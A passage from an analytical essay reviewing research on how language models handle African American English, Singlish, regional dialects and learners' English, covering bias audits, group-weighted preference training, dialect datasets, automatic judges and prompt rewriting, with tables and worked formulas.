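Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, followed up with two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B. They asked the models to respond in one sentence to about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others left out the biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (an informal variety of Singaporean English) or standard English.

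Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence when the biography said "Black" instead of "White", whereas Qwen never refused. The prompts differed by only one word, so this is good evidence that Gemma reacted to the stated identity.

Gemma rarely refused the dialect prompts, and Haq and Saldías also argue from this that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that bypasses safety training. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that Gemma evaded prompts instead of openly refusing them. Nearly 98% of the failures were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt.

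| Instruction | Biography | Evasions by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | None | 95 |
| African American English | None | 116 |
| Singlish | None | 16 |
| Standard English | Black | 630 |
| Standard English | White and Singaporean combined | 848 |

Without a biography, Gemma evaded slightly more prompts in African American English than in standard English. The difference between prompts with and without a biography was large. A sales executive who asks for help and then supplies half a sentence about anarchism may seem to have pasted the wrong text. The experiment did not include a fourth combination, a biography followed by an instruction in dialect, which would be needed to test for a dialect jailbreak.

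### Reacting to wording without guessing who wrote it

If a model treats dialect as a sign of the user's race, writing in African American English should have a similar effect to stating that one is Black. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, where the correct advice never depended on race. The study signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, and tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

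For each request, the researchers measured how much a signal of the user's race changed the answer. The changes caused by names correlated at 0.84 with those caused by direct statements, but the changes caused by dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with those caused by the other signals. In six of nine combinations of model and type of advice, dialect also shifted the answers in the opposite direction from most other signals. An audit that used only dialect, or only names, could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how a model treats Black users in general.

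Earlier studies also differ on which signal matters most. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of race in users' writing consistently changed models' advice, including lower salary recommendations for non-White applicants. Tonneau and colleagues reused many of its questions but found almost no average difference between the conversation histories of Black and White users. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that calling someone a dialect speaker led to more negative judgments than showing the model text in that dialect. Neither Tonneau's study nor Bui's measured how helpful a full answer would be, because the first recorded yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts and the second recorded judgments about people.

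When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of users who had said they were Black, but for only 10% of those who wrote in African American English. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its advice changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. A model's guess may not fully reflect what it has inferred internally, but the result suggests that wording can change an answer even when the model doesn't identify the writer's race. Different training prompts could plausibly reduce this kind of effect.

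## Collecting from more people and changing how much they count

Three changes could help a developer serve the tenant who writes that her landlord "don't never be home", and each fixes a different problem. The developer could collect prompts from people who write like her, ask such people to judge answers to existing prompts, or keep the same data and give some of it more weight.

| Change | What it can repair | What it leaves as it was |
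|---|---|---|
| New prompts from missing groups | The shortage of their wording | Bad rankings, if the same annotators judge the answers |
| New judges for existing prompts | Rankings that misread a dialect or reflect one group's taste | The wording of the prompts |
| New weights on existing data | An average that favors the larger group | Anything missing from the data |

Collecting new prompts addresses the skew in the data, which is the first link in the causal chain, and the resulting shortage of examples. Adding new judges or changing the weights affects only the second link, the training signal. Some studies make two of these changes at once. In PRISM, for example, participants both wrote the prompts and rated the answers, so counting a participant more heavily gives more weight to their prompts as well as their ratings.

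### The weight at which training rejects a harmful change

Instead of weighting each group by its share of the prompts, a developer can set the weights directly. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group *g*'s examples, the weighted objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_g w_g\,L_g(\theta), \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

Take the earlier example of an adjustment that raises the average reward by 0.01 for group A and lowers it by 0.10 for group B. If *w* is the weight on B, the overall average changes by

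$$(1-w)(0.01)-w(0.10)=0.01-0.11\,w$$

This is negative when *w* is above 0.01/0.11, or about 9.1%, and training then rejects the adjustment.

If B supplies 5% of the prompts, the developer can cross the threshold by counting each of B's prompts slightly more than 1.9 times. In a set of 1,000 prompts, the developer could also cross it by collecting 46 more from B, which would give the model new examples to learn from.

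The 9% figure applies only to these numbers. In general, the threshold is A's gain divided by the sum of A's gain and B's loss. If B lost only 0.02, B would need a third of the weight to stop the change, so a modest weight prevents only changes that cause B large losses.

A stricter objective looks only at the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The groups' shares no longer matter. If B already has the lower reward, training won't make any change that lowers it further, however much A's reward would rise. It would make the adjustment above only if B's reward had started more than 0.10 higher than A's.

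*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to this objective. The method draws an example, raises the weight of its group according to the loss on that example, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then updates the model using the new weights. Examples from small groups count for more, to make up for being drawn less often.

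The researchers tested a closely related version on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, training a small model to prefer each country's most common answer. The worst-group objective lowered the highest loss and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two that started out worst were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. In that case, weighting small groups more heavily would have missed Japan. The test measured agreement with national opinion, not whether people in those countries would get more useful answers.

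Worst-group training can also go wrong if it compares rewards instead of losses. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) trains a reward model for each group and tunes the chat model for the group with the lowest expected reward. Subtracting the same amount from all of one group's scores is harmless in ordinary tuning, but here it could make a well-served group look like the worst off. Ramesh and colleagues' method avoids this because its loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores.

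### What the extra weight costs

Heavier weights make training depend more on a few examples. A standard measure of the loss in precision is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of prompt *i*. If 50 of 1,000 prompts come from B, counting each 1.9 times gives an effective sample of about 966. If only 10 come from B, each needs a weight of 9.9 to reach the threshold, and the effective sample falls to about 602. Any oddities in those 10 prompts count 9.9 times too. Weighting may also do little for a large model that already fits all of B's training examples, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did with its 56 rare photographs.

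Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, measured how much less well worst-group training works when a group is small. They simulated a majority and a minority with different tastes. In movie reviews, for example, both groups wanted short text, but the minority also wanted it to be positive. They compared MaxMin-RLHF, which learns each group's reward model separately, with their own method, which uses all the data to learn features that both groups share. The table shows how well the answers satisfied the minority.

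| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate | Reviews: shared | Math: separate | Math: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

In a replication of an earlier experiment on reviews, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority nearly as well as the majority only when the minority's share reached about 20%. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but on math problems it did worse than separate models at minority shares of 15% and 20%. The benefit for small minorities is encouraging for dialect speakers, who want many of the same things from an answer as everyone else. But the simulated groups differed in which answers they preferred, not in how they worded prompts.

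These methods also require knowing which group each user belongs to. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, which is easy when the groups are countries. Few users would label their own dialect or fluency, and software that detects these makes mistakes. If half the prompts that a detector flags as dialect are actually standard English, half the extra weight goes to the wrong people.

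Accuracy may fall for the majority as well. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models on two datasets in which some users had common preferences and others had rare ones. The table shows how often each model predicted users' choices correctly.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
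| Personalized (P-RLHF) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, the reweighted model was 41 points more accurate than the ordinary one for the minority and 2.4 points less accurate for the majority. Most of the minority's gain may not come from the weights, because a personalized model without them did almost as well. On Personal-LLM, both groups gained, so the majority does not always lose accuracy.

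PAFO first trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' score differences. This nearly eliminated the majority's loss on DSP. The finished model doesn't need group labels, but it uses each user's identity and history.

### Judges can choose only from what they see

A learner who wants a simpler answer can't express that preference if all the answers on offer are equally dense. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a similar problem with values. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, which answers to everyday prompts they preferred. They also had 21 models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers leaned so consistently towards secular and self-expressive values that they matched only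 41% of people's preferences.

When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. To test whether this variety affected training, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the most traditional answer to each of PRISM's prompts, then tuned a small Llama model on these choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, GPT-4o judged the tuned model more traditional than the untuned one 56% of the time. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, the figure was 81%.

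The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a preference dataset collected in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Llama wrote 1,146 opening prompts in English, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. Annotators wrote the remaining opening prompts and all the follow-up messages. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same request.

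The tuning experiments tested whether a model could learn a set of values from GPT-4o's choices. They did not use Community Alignment's own comparisons or measure whether anyone got more useful answers.

### How a diverse dataset can miss less fluent writers

Community Alignment's annotators in every country had to know some English. The task instructions were in English, and annotators explained their choices in English, which let the vendor's staff check the explanations. Outside India, annotators also had to be native speakers of their country's language. The English prompts therefore come from native speakers in the United States and from Indians who knew English better than Hindi. Some of those Indians may have had fairly limited English, since a Tamil speaker may know even less Hindi, but they still had to pass the English screen.

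The annotators were also highly educated. In each country, between 74% and 82% had completed post-secondary education or gone on to graduate study. Zhang and colleagues hoped to match the education levels of each country's AI users but couldn't, and they suspect that the English requirement made this harder. They created a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but none of those categories measures fluency.

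The researchers told Llama to remove any prompts it had written that were "garbled or do not make sense". This filter discarded no learner's writing, because it applied only to machine-written prompts. But it left the shared prompts, which many people judged, with little of the broken English that real users write. Adding more countries would not fix this if each new group of annotators judged the same polished prompts.

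To reach less fluent writers, a developer would have to select people directly by their fluency in English. The developer could give instructions in people's first languages, let them explain their choices in those languages, and leave their English prompts uncorrected. Some of the prompts would be impossible to understand, but the writers could explain what they had meant.

### Native speakers judging questions about their own culture

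*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how well models serve users. It assembled 3,490 questions on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, such as whether a gift of 40 yuan is unlucky. Many came from existing datasets, and native speakers wrote 646 more about social norms and everyday knowledge. Native speakers then rated about 31,700 answers, mostly from nine language models, on a scale from 1 to 10.

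The researchers tuned four models with DPO, pairing the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question. They tested the models on 150 new questions per culture, asked in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese. GPT-4o scored the answers against reference answers written by people, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

| Model | Chinese: before → after | Arabic: before → after | Japanese: before → after |
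|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

These are gains in answer quality, because most of the questions have better and worse answers regardless of the user's opinions. But native judgments were not always the reason for the gains, since Llama improved about as much in Arabic when the researchers tuned it on a translated general-purpose preference dataset. In Chinese, though, CARE raised Llama's score by 1.10 points, while the general data raised it by only 0.38.

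Preference tuning also couldn't supply facts that a model lacked. Mistral's score on Chinese people, places and other cultural entities was only 3.03 before tuning and fell to 2.43 afterwards. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before native judgments can help.

One experiment suggests that giving part of one group's share of the training data to other groups need not make a model serve the first group worse. The researchers trained Llama on the same number of pairs each time, either all about the local culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. Replacing half of the local pairs with foreign ones did not measurably lower the scores, which went from 4.87 to 4.94 on questions about Chinese culture and from 3.51 to 3.54 on Arab culture.

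CARE changed the prompts and the judges at the same time, and it changed the prompts' subject matter rather than their wording. Only nine people, all students or graduates, provided the main ratings. The results are good evidence that a small amount of local expertise can improve answers about local life, but we can learn little from them about people who ask ordinary questions in less fluent language.

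### Drawing a jury from the annotators

Citizens' assemblies choose their members by a lottery with quotas, a practice called sortition. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used it to choose raters from PRISM. The quotas matched US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. PRISM had 1,394 usable raters, but the largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people. Only 56 of them came from PRISM's US study, so the panel resembled the US population in demographics but not in where its members lived.

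The researchers tuned Llama models using two kinds of panel. The hard panel included only the 145 people drawn in one lottery, while the soft panel included everyone, weighted by their chance of being drawn. They compared the resulting models with an untuned model, a model tuned on everyone without weights, and a model tuned on a US sample that PRISM's creators had selected.

The researchers tested the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had developed in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions about the principles and ranked the five models' answers. A model earned four points for first place and none for last. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The average number of passes through the data is calculated from the number of training steps.

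| Training data | People | Answer pairs | Passes | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No tuning | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, while the soft panel's model beat it only 52.0% of the time. This gap is odd if representativeness explains the hard panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft objective equals the average hard objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so both should benefit from better representation.

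Repetition could explain the difference. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with less data trained on each pair more often, and their ranking matches the number of passes they made over the data. When the researchers retrained the hard-panel and US-sample models for fewer steps, the order stayed the same, but the hard-panel model still made about 12 passes and the US-sample model about 7. A model trained equally long on data from 145 randomly drawn people would be a better control. The researchers also drew only one panel, so the result could be due to chance.

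The study used a language model to measure how well answers fitted a set of public principles. This is closer to measuring agreement with people's values than how well the answers served them. None of the quotas concerned language, and a quota for hesitant writers would have had very few people to draw on because PRISM required fluent English.

### Learning from people who needed the answer

Annotators often have to guess what someone else's prompt means, but the user who wrote it knows and can clarify it with a reply such as "no, I meant the deposit." Feedback from real use includes both the user's own wording and their judgment of the response, so it could correct the skew in the prompts and some of the errors in the rankings.

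*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 13% contained one or the other, and dissatisfaction was more than twice as common as satisfaction. When a user complained about an answer, it became the rejected answer in a pair. GPT-4 then summarized what the user wanted and wrote a better answer. In another version, smaller models wrote both answers. The full dataset has 20,281 examples. Shi and colleagues report that models tuned on the data matched users' stated preferences better.

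These complaints show how well a model serves people more directly than an opinion survey does, because they concern real tasks. But the researchers did not break the results down by dialect or fluency, and the method could miss the people who are served worst, since someone who gives up after a bad answer leaves no complaint. GPT-4 also has to recognize each complaint, and its agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was only moderate (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If it misses more complaints written in dialect or broken English, the dataset will underrepresent the failures it should correct.

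Real conversations also contain private information. Community Alignment told annotators to leave out names, addresses and anything else that could identify them. But a tenant asking a model to write a letter has good reason to include these details, along with the name of her landlord, who hasn't agreed to have it collected. Deleting names helps, but a distinctive way of writing can also identify someone, and developers can't remove it without losing the wording they set out to collect.

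Accepting a product's terms of use is weak evidence that someone consents to training on their conversations, especially if they struggle to read the terms. Asking separately, in plain language and in the user's first language, would be fairer. But fewer people would agree, and those who did might write differently from those who refused. A developer who wanted to weight the conversations by group would also have to ask users about their backgrounds or infer them from their writing, which creates another sensitive record. Paying fewer people to volunteer and correct their own conversations would avoid many of these problems, but each prompt would cost more.

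## Adding varied wording to training data and rewriting prompts

Paying people to write new prompts is expensive, so developers have looked for cheaper options. They can reword existing prompts and train on the reworded versions, or leave the model unchanged and rewrite each user's prompt before the model answers it.

### One answer for two wordings

Rewording existing training data is a form of data augmentation. The developer takes a prompt *x* with a good answer *y*, rewords the prompt to get *x̃*, and checks that it still asks for the same thing. The model then trains on both versions with the same answer. In instruction tuning, the error for the pair is

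$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)\;-\;\lambda\,\log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,\tilde{x})$$

where λ sets how much the reworded copy counts. (Paraphrase training for reward models has a similar aim, but Wu and colleagues reworded the answers.)

The benefit depends on how the rewording differs from the original. Each version below starts from the prompt "My landlord keeps people's deposits. What should I write to him?"

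| Rewording | The request |
|---|---|
| Random typos | My lanldord keeps peopel's deposits. What shuold I write to him? |
| African American English | My landlord be keeping people deposits. What should I write to him? |
| A learner's English | My landlord always keep deposit of the people. What I should write to him? |

The typos carry no meaning, and a model can correct them by guessing the nearest ordinary word. The dialect version uses the usual spellings, but the model has to learn rules such as the habitual "be" and the use of word order to show possession. The learner's version mixes regular patterns from the writer's first language with one-off mistakes. A language model could also write less fluent versions of existing prompts, as one did for FABLE.

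Keeping the old answer for a reworded prompt is safe only if the prompt's meaning stays the same, since a change in meaning can make the answer wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the effects of errors in training answers and errors in input text on three small or older models. Wrong answers in 40% of the examples cut one model's accuracy at judging the tone of reviews from 94% to 58%. Typos and grammar errors in the input never lowered a score by more than about two points, and they sometimes raised it.

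If rewording a prompt changes its meaning, the answer paired with it may no longer be correct. Liu and colleagues used a tool to simulate beginners, and about one in six of its approved rewrites changed the prompt's meaning. If a developer used the tool to replace half the prompts in a dataset, about one example in twelve would have a changed meaning and possibly a wrong answer.

### Training on damaged instructions

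Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned four base models on 122,806 examples. In separate runs, they altered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions but left the answers unchanged. The six kinds of alteration were dropping small words such as "the" and "is", and misspelling, deleting, shuffling, replacing and inserting words. Each kind except the first affected about a quarter of the words.

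The table shows accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks, first with clean test instructions and then with all of them altered.

| Model | Base model | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned with half altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.7% → 54.9% | 66.8% → 50.6% | 67.0% → 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% → 55.0% | 63.0% → 56.5% | 62.7% → 56.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.7% → 68.1% | 83.8% → 70.8% | 83.3% → 70.6% |
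| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.3% → 68.1% | 81.8% → 70.1% | 81.2% → 70.6% |

In the smaller Qwen model, tuning on clean instructions widened the accuracy gap between clean and altered test instructions from 11.8 points to 16.2. When half the training instructions were altered, the gap was only 12.2 points. Because the training runs differed only in prompt wording, this is direct evidence that tuning on clean instructions can make a model worse at handling altered ones. In the other three models, however, clean tuning improved accuracy on altered instructions, and altering half the training instructions changed that accuracy by half a point or less.

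Altering every training instruction did little harm either. On exam questions, it raised the larger Llama's accuracy from 78.1% to 78.6% with unaltered test instructions and from 71.4% to 72.8% with altered ones.

One reason may be that a model can often work out the task without the instruction. The reasoning tests included three solved examples, and many training instructions came with a text to work on. In a smaller experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in each training instruction. A model tuned on the shuffled instructions did at least as well on clean tests as one tuned on intact instructions.

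Randomly deleting small words from training data could teach a model to rely less on them, which might make it worse at understanding some dialects. In African American English, for example, the word "done" can show that an action is complete. The study did not test any dialect.

### From random noise to dialect

Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, tested whether adding noise to training text helps a model handle dialects it has not trained on. They continued pretraining Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text. One version trained on clean text, another on text with random letters inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped, and three more on text with other kinds of noise. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, using only standard text, and tested the classifiers on dialects.

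In one example, a request in South Tyrolean German was to set an alarm. The original model mistook it for a restaurant booking, but recognized it correctly after training on noisy text. The table shows the gains in dialect scores for each language, averaged over three tasks.

| Language | How its dialects mainly differ in these tests | Gain from clean text | Gain from noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
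| German | Spelling | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Italian | Regional words and spelling | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Arabic | Words, word forms and spelling | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Clean text alone produced about two thirds of the average gain from noisy text, so much of the benefit came from more training on text in the language. Adding noise helped most in German, where the dialects differ mainly in spelling, and added nothing in Arabic. Written African American English differs from standard English largely in grammar, so the effect of noise there may be closer to the Arabic result than the German one. The tests used classifiers, so they do not show that a chat model would give better answers.

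Developers can use real dialect text instead of noise. *DiaLLM* continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, including Nigerian, Indian and Jamaican, and then applied ordinary instruction tuning. The table shows scores on the same language-understanding tasks in standard English and in African American English.

| Model | At the start: standard, dialect | After dialect text | After instruction tuning |
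|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4, 56.1 | 59.1, 50.3 | 64.0, 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9, 43.2 | 46.6, 38.8 | 49.3, 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8, 52.8 | 50.6, 42.3 | 50.8, 43.7 |

The extra pretraining on dialect text lowered the standard and dialect scores in all three models. After instruction tuning, the gap between the two scores was smaller than at the start in every model, but only Qwen had improved much on the dialect version. Gemma's gap shrank because its standard score fell more than its dialect score. Qwen's gain might have come from instruction tuning alone, since the comparison includes no model tuned without the dialect pretraining.

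### Grammar to understand but not to copy

Written rules can imitate dialect grammar, but random noise cannot. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) created parallel conversations in nine national varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. It took candidate grammar rules from eWAVE, a catalogue of dialect features compiled by linguists, and used language models to suggest differences in vocabulary and spelling.

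Native linguists then rated how common each feature is, from 1 (absent) to 4 (pervasive or obligatory). Where no expert was available, three speakers from different backgrounds gave the ratings. The software would use a rule 30% of the time for a rating of 2 and 60% of the time for a rating of 3. The new ratings matched the catalogue's for only 34% of the grammatical features.

Earlier software that relied on the catalogue produced "Thou have any tips" as an Irish user's question, which Irish annotators called archaic. The new version produces "What tips ye have" and changes "linen closet" to "hot press". Three native speakers of each of six varieties compared the two systems' output and found the new version's more natural in 98.8% of pairs.

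The linguists also marked which features a model should use in its own replies. They ruled out up to 90% of the grammatical features in the catalogue, depending on the variety. For example, all of them considered the filler "like" common among users but wrong for a model. Native speakers who compared replies also preferred the restrained version, choosing it in 81% of pairs and the version with users' grammar in 4%, though the preference was weaker for Indian English (53% against 6%).

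These results fit the doubts about mirroring that dialect speakers expressed in other studies. They also suggest building training pairs with the full range of dialect grammar in the prompt and mostly standard grammar in the answer.

Oh and colleagues tuned Qwen3 8B on their data to identify a user's dialect and to choose the matching reply from a list. Accuracy on single-turn conversations rose from about 30% to about 90%. On real text from six countries, accuracy at identifying the dialect rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. Dialect can matter because it changes what a request means. For example, a British user who orders "red pants" wants underwear. But the researchers did not test whether the tuned model gave more useful answers, and a model can interpret a request correctly without being able to identify its dialect.

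### When speakers disagree about the answers

Rules can generate dialect prompts, but preference data also needs people to judge the answers. Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, studied how well this judging works for African American English, three British dialects and, for comparison, West Frisian, a language closely related to English. They adapted 1,000 prompts to each variety and told four models to answer in that variety. Three native speakers then checked each answer against six criteria, including correctness, grammar and use of the right variety, and an answer counted as good only if it passed all six.

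The researchers also tuned a small model, Qwen3 8B, to predict the speakers' verdicts, because a reliable automatic judge could label far more answers than people can. They tested it on about 200 answers per variety. In the table, an agreement score of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Variety | Good answers, Claude Opus 4.1 | Good answers, Qwen3 8B | Agreement between speakers | Judge's accuracy: before → after tuning |
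|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 96.4% | 79.8% | 0.98 | 87.2% → 91.6% |
| Yorkshire | 97.6% | 94.2% | 0.96 | 84.2% → 96.0% |
| Geordie (Tyneside) | 71.0% | 56.0% | 0.67 | 64.0% → 62.6% |
| West Frisian | 39.0% | 7.2% | 0.61 | 71.9% → 76.8% |
| Cornish English | 58.3% | 18.7% | 0.51 | 55.2% → 70.0% |

The figures for good answers partly measure how well models write dialect. Some of the failed answers for Cornish English were in Cornish, a Celtic language, and many of the failed answers for African American English were in standard English. A tenant who asked for a letter might be very happy with one in standard English, even though it counted as a failure. The high score for African American English also comes from models that were given the user's dialect and instructions to use it, which is rare in ordinary use.

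Human verdicts seem to have improved the judge for every variety except Geordie, but two of the gains are doubtful. If a share *p* of the answers is good, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of *p*. Its F1 score, which combines the share of good answers it approves with the share of its approvals that are correct, is

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For *p* = 0.916, this gives 95.6%, and for *p* = 0.960, it gives 98.0%. These figures equal the tuned judge's F1 scores for African American English and Yorkshire, so the judge can have caught very few bad answers in either dialect. The gain for Cornish English is more convincing because good and bad answers were more evenly mixed there.

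High approval rates also inflate the measure of agreement. Two raters who each approved a random 96% of answers would score about 0.92 on it. Speakers of African American English and Yorkshire English may therefore have agreed so closely mainly because nearly every answer was good.

Training on labels from language models had mixed effects. Models wrote and labelled 1,000 new examples per variety, and the judge learned to assess each criterion separately.

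| Variety | Untuned judge | Human labels | Machine-made data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | 85.6% | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| West Frisian | 73.6% | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| Cornish English | 55.7% | 63.1% | 46.3% |

Machine-generated data hurt performance in Cornish English, the dialect where models had been worst at judging answers, probably because the data contained the models' own mistakes and the judge learned them.

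Li and de Wynter also tried preference tuning with DPO, for Cornish English only. The resulting judge was 52.7% accurate, 17.3 points below the judge trained on human labels but only 2.5 points below the untuned one. That smaller gap is about five of the roughly 200 test answers, so DPO may have had no real effect. The researchers suggest DPO is poor at teaching a model something new.

They attribute the low agreement to a shortage of speakers. A small dialect has less writing for models to learn from, fewer possible annotators, and less settled ideas about spelling and grammar. They estimate that Cornish English has at most 570,000 speakers, compared with more than 30 million for African American English. This explanation is plausible, but four dialects with three raters each are too few to establish it. The Cornish answers also varied more in quality, which makes disagreement more likely.

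Whatever its cause, disagreement weakens preference data. If each of three raters independently picks the better of two answers with probability *q*, the majority is right with probability

$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)$$

For *q* = 0.9 this is 97%, and for *q* = 0.7 it is 78%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matched these labels would score the better answer 3.5 points higher in the first case and only 1.3 points higher in the second. Using eleven raters with *q* = 0.7 would raise the majority's accuracy to 92%, but a developer may struggle to hire that many for a small dialect. Extra raters also can't resolve a real disagreement about what good Cornish English looks like.

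Developers could avoid some of these disputes by asking speakers only whether an answer in standard English solves the problem. Automatic judges had the most trouble with the criteria about dialect and grammar, and much less with whether an answer was correct or complete. People may also find it easier to agree on correctness and completeness.

### Rewriting the prompt first

A developer can avoid retraining by having a model rewrite each prompt before answering it. This adds one step per request and works with any chat model. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on instructions for sorting text into categories. They damaged the instructions with typos or swapped words, such as "Estimating the emotion" for "Evaluate the sentiment". The table shows the share of the original accuracy lost to this damage, averaged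 over two models.

| Repair method | Loss from swapped words | Loss from typos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Replace words to make the instruction more predictable | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Answer several rewrites and take a vote | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| Ask the model to repair the instruction, up to five times | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| The same, with a model tuned to make repairs | 7.2% | 3.0% |

Repeatedly repairing prompts without tuning removed about 80% of the loss from typos, but only 28% of the loss from swapped words. Making the instruction more predictable hurt performance, which suggests that a rewrite can sound more standard but be further from what the user meant.

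Dialect prompts are harder to rewrite because the rewriting model has to know what the dialect words mean. *DialectGen* (2025) tested rewriting for image generators and found improvements of at most 6.8%. The rewriting model often left dialect words unchanged, such as the Indian English "dai" (midwife), and the image generator still could not interpret them. A rewriting model could also change the habitual "be" to "is", and the request would read well but its meaning would change.

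Checking the result afterwards could catch some of these errors. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025), one agent reads a summary of the user's dialect, translates the question into standard English, and later checks whether the answer fits what the user wanted. The risk of changing a question's meaning may be small for many requests. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) converted standard questions into African American English and back, and found that the meaning changed in only a small proportion. But models may find machine-generated dialect easier to convert back than dialect written by a person.

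*DialectGen* points out that real systems can't reliably tell which prompts are in dialect, so they have to rewrite every prompt. Suppose 5% of prompts are in dialect and rewriting raises accuracy on them by 3 points. If it also lowered accuracy on the other 95% by more than 0.16 points, average accuracy would fall. The developer could limit the loss by giving the model both versions of the prompt, or by showing users the rewrite and letting them correct it. However, corrections take time, and a language learner might not notice a mistake in the rewrite.

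Rewriting also treats the user's English as the problem. Asking people to rephrase their own requests would be worse, because they would have to do the work. Even automatic rewriting removes information the model could use in its reply. Kou and colleagues found that five deployed chatbots answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, which they could not do if they saw only a standard English version. And if a company stored only the rewritten prompts and later trained on them, its data would contain even less of the wording that its models handle badly.
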